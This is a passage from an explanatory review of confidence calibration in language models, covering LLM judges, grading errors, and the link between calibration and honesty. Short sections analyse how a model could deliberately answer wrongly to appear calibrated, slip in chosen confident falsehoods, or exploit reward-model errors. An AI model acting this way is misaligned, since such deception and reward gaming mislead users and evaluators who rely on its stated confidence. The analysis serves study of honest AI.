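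Newer language model judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The paper also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text, and found that all eight were sensitive to order. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

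The decision models were well calibrated on ordinary answers but still biased, since rewriting answers in emotional language creates a different set of answers. However, most of the irrelevant cues mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure of, so its probabilities still gave some indication of which verdicts might be reversed.

### Repeating, combining and abstaining

Like semantic entropy, repeated judging can reveal only errors that vary between samples. In the JudgeBench study, agreement among ten verdicts had a higher ECE than stated confidence for 9 of the 14 models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that a judge that always picks the first answer would be perfectly consistent across repeats. Repeated judging is more useful if the order of the answers changes between repeats.

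Combining different judges can help more. Tian, Han and colleagues gave a model the verdicts and explanations of several judges and asked it to make the final decision. When Qwen3-235B decided, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. A majority vote had an accuracy of 80.0% and an ECE of 0.108. But GPT-4o was no more accurate with the other judges' input than alone, and its ECE rose to 0.441, so the result depends on which model decides.

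Another option is to fit a linear probe to the judge's activations, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does. A judge can also abstain. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses human labels to choose a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. It sends cases below the threshold to a stronger judge. As with conformal filtering, the guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence.

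These methods depend on labeled examples that resemble the new cases. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested corrections on 13 judges, most of them small, and eight tasks. The main group's uncorrected confidence had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labeled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. Each test used only 24 answers, so the individual results are noisy, but a few labels from the right task seem to help more than a correction fitted on another task.

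### What a faulty judge does to measured accuracy

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). If a model is right 20% of the time, the judge accepts

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34

of its answers, so an accuracy of 20% reads as 34%. An accuracy of 90% reads as 83%. The two kinds of error cancel only at an accuracy of 67%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical testing. If p is the share of answers that the judge accepts, then

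corrected accuracy = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.34 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.20. The researcher has to estimate both rates from answers that people have graded, and dividing by 0.7 magnifies any error in those estimates. If people have graded 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the 95% interval around the 20% estimate runs from about 11% to 29%, however many answers the judge grades. The correction becomes unreliable when the judge performs close to chance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured a denominator of 0.41 on pairs of chat responses but only 0.05 on the correctness of code. Dividing by 0.05 would magnify errors twentyfold.

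The judge's error rates may also differ between models. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of each model's right answers. If it also accepts 30% of one model's wrong answers because they are better written, but only 20% of the other's, the measured accuracies are 78% and 76%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small bias like this can reverse the order of two closely matched models, and that researchers need to justify using one set of error rates for both. The human grades can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimated rates then describe agreement with the human graders, not with the truth.

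### How tone can bend a calibration curve

A faulty judge also changes a reliability diagram. With the error rates above, a bin with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.2 + 0.7a. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore appear underconfident at low confidence (measured accuracy of 0.27 at a confidence of 0.10) and overconfident at high confidence (0.83 at 0.90). If the error rates are the same at every level of confidence, the researcher can correct each bin with Lee and colleagues' formula. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar correction for classifiers, which requires knowing only the average label error in each bin, not which labels are wrong.

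This simple correction fails if the judge reacts to how confident an answer sounds. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content, and gave the judge a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's answers, it accepted 92.7% of right answers without these phrases but only 73.7% with them. It rejected 82.1% of wrong answers without the phrases and 88.6% with them.

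Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whether or not it hedges, so its hedges are uninformative. GPT-4o's grading errors would make its plain answers appear right 70% of the time and its hedged answers 55%, so the hedges would look informative. If a calibrated model hedges at 60% confidence and writes plainly at 90%, the measured accuracies would be 49% and 85%, and the hedged answers would look badly overconfident. Correcting these values requires separate error rates for hedged and plain answers.

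The size of this effect depends on the judge. It was smaller when GPT-4o judged another system's answers, and slight when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Human graders were almost unaffected. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, though each group graded only 100 answers. All the models used as judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to confidence pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any method, while errors that depend on the same feature as the confidence score favor some methods over others. Their main example is length. Long answers have a lower product of token probabilities, and some word-overlap measures mark them wrong too often, so this product looks better at finding mistakes than it is. Length alone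 was a competitive confidence score under such measures, but it ranked last when a language model graded the answers.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language model judges, which agreed best with people on 450 answers. They warn against using the same model as the judge and the source of confidence, since its errors in the two roles are likely to be related.

### When graders train other models

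In reinforcement learning, a grader's errors become part of the reward. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the average reward for a right answer is only 0.7 higher than for a wrong one, instead of 1 higher. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes this as scaling the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Uniform errors like these slow learning but don't change its direction.

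Grading errors that depend on an answer's tone change how a model learns to express confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time and earns an average of 0.70 for plain answers but 0.55 for hedged ones, training would remove its hedges. Reward models that prefer confident statements have a similar effect.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem, because it calibrates the model to the judge's verdicts. With the faulty judge from the earlier example, a model that is right 20% of the time would score best by stating 34% confidence.

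Training a language model against a well-calibrated grader can also make the grader overconfident, because the language model may start to produce responses unlike those the grader learned from. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed at first, but later the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. They took this as a sign that the language model was exploiting the reward model's errors. This is one reason they favor collecting new comparisons during training, so that the reward model can learn from the kinds of responses it now scores.

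## Is calibration enough for honest uncertainty?

Calibration is not enough for honest uncertainty, but it is the part outsiders can check most easily. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still be calibrated, and so can a model that deliberately gives wrong answers.

### Why calibration is an attractive standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system honest if it never asserts anything it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one whose beliefs nobody can identify. In a network of systems, the part that makes a false statement might believe it, like a company spokesperson who repeats what misinformed or dishonest colleagues told her.

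An evaluator can check calibration with only the stated confidences and the right answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence targets to benchmarks, which would let an evaluator also check models that never state a number. Suppose a model answers certain questions when the instructions require 75% confidence, but declines the same questions when they require 90%. Its confidence on those questions should be between 75% and 90%, and if it is calibrated, the share of its answers that are right should be in the same range.

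Kadavath and colleagues hold that honesty requires recognizing what one does and doesn't know. They argue that a model with calibrated answers to "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about its own knowledge. But the model could have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, they compared two about equally capable models with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's, so general difficulty doesn't fully explain the predictions.

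### Calibrated forecasts without knowledge

A forecaster who always gives the same probability needs to know only the average accuracy to be calibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibrated rain forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing the forecasts partly at random.

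Randomness is essential because, if a forecaster follows a fixed rule, it could rain on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather. Both players know the past, but each makes the day's choice without seeing the other's. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could easily be calibrated by announcing each day's probability of rain under that strategy, rounded to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% would then mean a real probability between 65% and 75%, and over many such days the share with rain would be close to that range.

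So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that a single randomized strategy works against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, or 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

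*Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) notes that one can read the theorem as bad news, since an uninformed meteorologist can imitate an expert. This is less of a problem for ordinary tests of language models, because the strategy depends on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. A model that answers a fixed set of questions gets no such feedback, although a developer does when repeatedly adjusting the model's confidence using graded answers.

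The usual reply is to test for more than calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one is miscalibrated but has a Brier score of 0.0625. One who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores a worse 0.25. The first forecaster's error is also easy to fix. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with how often it rained after the same forecast in the past removes the loss from miscalibration in the long run. This can't help the second forecaster, who gives the same forecast for rainy and dry days.

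Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that one perfectly calibrated forecaster can do at least as well as another on the Brier score but worse on a different proper score. So the more informative of two calibrated models can depend on the decisions people make with them.

Calibration still protects users, as the earlier bound on the loss from taking confidences at face value shows. The same paper shows that this loss equals the calibration error when the error is measured with the scoring rule that fits the user's decision.

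### Matching the numbers on purpose

Philosophers have debated calibration as a standard for belief since the 1980s. Bas van Fraassen's *Calibration* (1983) likened the role of calibration for degrees of belief to the role of truth for outright beliefs. Teddy Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) objected that, over a short run, a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to misreport their opinions.

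A forecaster can sometimes lower their expected calibration error by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose they correctly think that five events each have a 60% chance and five others an 80% chance. Reporting these numbers gives an expected squared calibration error of 0.04, entirely from chance. Reporting 70% for all ten halves it to 0.02, because chance variation averages out more in one group of ten than in two groups of five. The honest forecasts have the better expected Brier score, 0.20 compared with 0.21 (lower is better). James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) evaluates degrees of belief by their accuracy, or closeness to the truth, instead of by calibration.

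A model could also change its answers to fit its stated confidence. Suppose it knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and states 70% confidence every time. If it deliberately gets 20 of those 90 wrong and misses the other ten, it gets 70 right and is perfectly calibrated.

Evans and colleagues describe a more selective deception, in which a system assigns 90% confidence to ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is calibrated, but it badly misleads listeners about the false statement, which it can choose for its own purposes. A proper scoring rule penalizes this. The system's Brier score is 0.09, but it would have scored 0 if it had assigned 100% to the true statements and 0% to the false one.

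But 0.09 is also the expected score of a sincere system that is right 90% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. An evaluator who sees only the answers and confidences can't distinguish deception from ignorance. Rare lies are even harder to detect this way, because replacing one right answer in 1,000 with a confident falsehood changes ECE by at most 0.001.

Finding such lies requires looking for the worst cases as well as measuring averages. Evans and colleagues suggest using a program to pose follow-up questions whenever a system makes a false statement. Evaluators could then require that the system never lie to defend an earlier mistake, and that it revise its first answer when its other answers contradict it.

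### Why calibrated base models state falsehoods

A base model can be calibrated in one sense and still state many falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

In their theorem, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also appear in real text with that probability, on average. This differs from the usual meaning of calibration, which concerns how often answers are right.

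Suppose each of a million training documents contains one arbitrary fact, all the facts are true, and 200,000 of them appear only once. A standard statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is that about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that is not in the training data. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would be miscalibrated, because it would give those documents no probability. A calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements that are not in its training data. The training data does not show which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

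In its simplest form, the theorem is

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets. With a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, a perfectly calibrated model in the example must state falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time.

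This version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without some assumption like this, the error term grows with the amount of training data until the bound is vacuous. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the exact relationship between the quantities varied a lot with model type, model size and data, so they use the theorem only as a qualitative guide.

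The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala think that most titles of published papers appear many times, so invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

### What the theorem leaves open for "I don't know"

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Being able to decline doesn't prevent this, because a model that matches its training text declines only about as often as the text does.

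Further training can change how often a model declines to answer. A program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. According to the theorem, it can't match the training text, but it could still be calibrated in the usual sense, since it could state 100% confidence in every answer it gives and always be right. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is therefore easy to misread, because the theorem doesn't force a chatbot to choose between calibrated confidence and avoiding falsehoods.

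Kalai and Vempala reprint GPT-4's reliability diagrams as an example of training that reduces false statements but worsens calibration. But they acknowledge that the diagrams show the probabilities of multiple-choice option letters, so the diagrams aren't direct evidence for the trade-off in the theorem.

A model can also give a false answer with appropriate confidence. If it names a random date as someone's birthday and gives that date a 1 in 365 chance of being right, it is calibrated, although it is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues call such sentences unnatural. "I don't know" would be more useful, but a reader who believes the stated probability isn't misled.

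### Calibration and sincerity

A statement of confidence is sincere if it matches the speaker's actual confidence. Sincerity and calibration can occur separately, as the table shows for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Held | Stated | Calibrated? | Sincere? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes | The model reports a good estimate |
| 95% | 70% | Yes | No | A correction lowers an overconfident model's number |
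| 95% | 95% | No | Yes | The model reports a bad estimate |
| 70% | 95% | No | No | Training rewarded confident wording |

The case in the second row is often harmless. A user with similar questions is better off with the corrected 70% than with the sincere 95%. But the correction may fail on other questions. A sincere model with a good internal estimate might do better there, because its stated confidence would change with the estimate.

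Rewarding sincerity alone is risky too. Evans and colleagues warn that if training rewards a model both for saying what it believes and for making a false statement, the model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. A calibration test can catch this because it compares the model's statements with the facts.

Testing whether a model is sincere requires some measure of what it believes. The earlier tests of hedging words used agreement among sampled answers, and others have used token probabilities, but it isn't clear that either is a belief. Evans and colleagues take no firm position on what counts as an AI system's belief, but they expect a good account to identify beliefs that predict the system's competent behavior and correspond naturally to the computations causing it.

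Token probabilities cause a model's output, but they are about which text comes next. In a sentence about a stranger's lunch, a model can reasonably assign a high probability to "sandwich" after "tuna" without any estimate of what the stranger ate.

Token confidence in a fixed answer also changed greatly in the earlier experiment that varied only the prompt. The new prompts contained no evidence about the answer, so a belief should not have changed that much. The total probability a model gives to all wordings of an answer is a better candidate for measuring belief. So is the estimate that Gemma 3 seemed to form before it was asked for its confidence, since altering that estimate changed the stated rating. Until researchers agree on a measure, an apparent failure of sincerity may only be a disagreement between two signals.

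### Ignorance and chance

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, and a 50% chance that Canberra, not Sydney, is Australia's capital. The first number reflects randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) and the second reflects ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Looking up the answer would help only with the second. Neither calibration nor a proper score requires the model to say which kind of uncertainty it has, so a user who sees only the 50% doesn't know whether to search for more information.

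In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate uncertainty caused by a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in ordinary text. A model that is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is right. Even a perfect model would be unsure how to continue "Vänern is", because many continuations are reasonable.

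One study used a larger model as a stand-in for perfect knowledge. When a small model was unsure of the next token, the study labeled its uncertainty as ignorance if the large model was confident, and as randomness if the large model was also unsure. Linear probes on the small model's activations predicted the label with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles also worked on other kinds of text, including code, with an AUROC above 0.8.

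The two models tended to be unsure about the same tokens, which could have made the task too easy, so Ahdritz and colleagues also trained separate probes for tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure. However, they left out borderline cases, and their labels count anything the large model doesn't know as randomness. The models were from the 2023 Llama and Pythia families, so the results are an early sign that activations contain this information, but they don't measure what current models can do.

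Their second method needs no labels. It adds a possible continuation to the prompt, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", and then repeats the original text. If the model lacked the fact, it should tend to copy the answer from the prompt. It should remain unsure if many continuations are reasonable. This method also worked better than chance.

A model may also be unsure what the user means. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. A confidence percentage wouldn't help much here, and the model would do better to ask which kind of phone the user means.

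### How people read confidence

People can misread a model's confidence even when it is calibrated and sincere. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

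Separate confidence labels had only small effects in a larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a phrase, or a figure of 85% or 30%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for low-confidence answers.

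The experiment measured first impressions. Participants saw only one answer, and high confidence was no more common on right answers than on wrong ones, so they couldn't learn how informative the confidence was. With enough feedback, even badly calibrated confidence can be useful. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's confidence was well calibrated for some participants and too high, too low or reversed for others. In every version, an ideal observer could have used the confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. When confidence is calibrated, users don't have to learn how to interpret the numbers, which matters because most people rarely find out whether a chatbot's answer was right.

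After participants in the screenshot experiment learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who saw high confidence and 0.41 among those who saw low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. Part of the difference may be that high confidence had raised expectations. Understating confidence to protect users' trust would also make the model less calibrated.

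Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even if the number is well calibrated, someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will probably check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.
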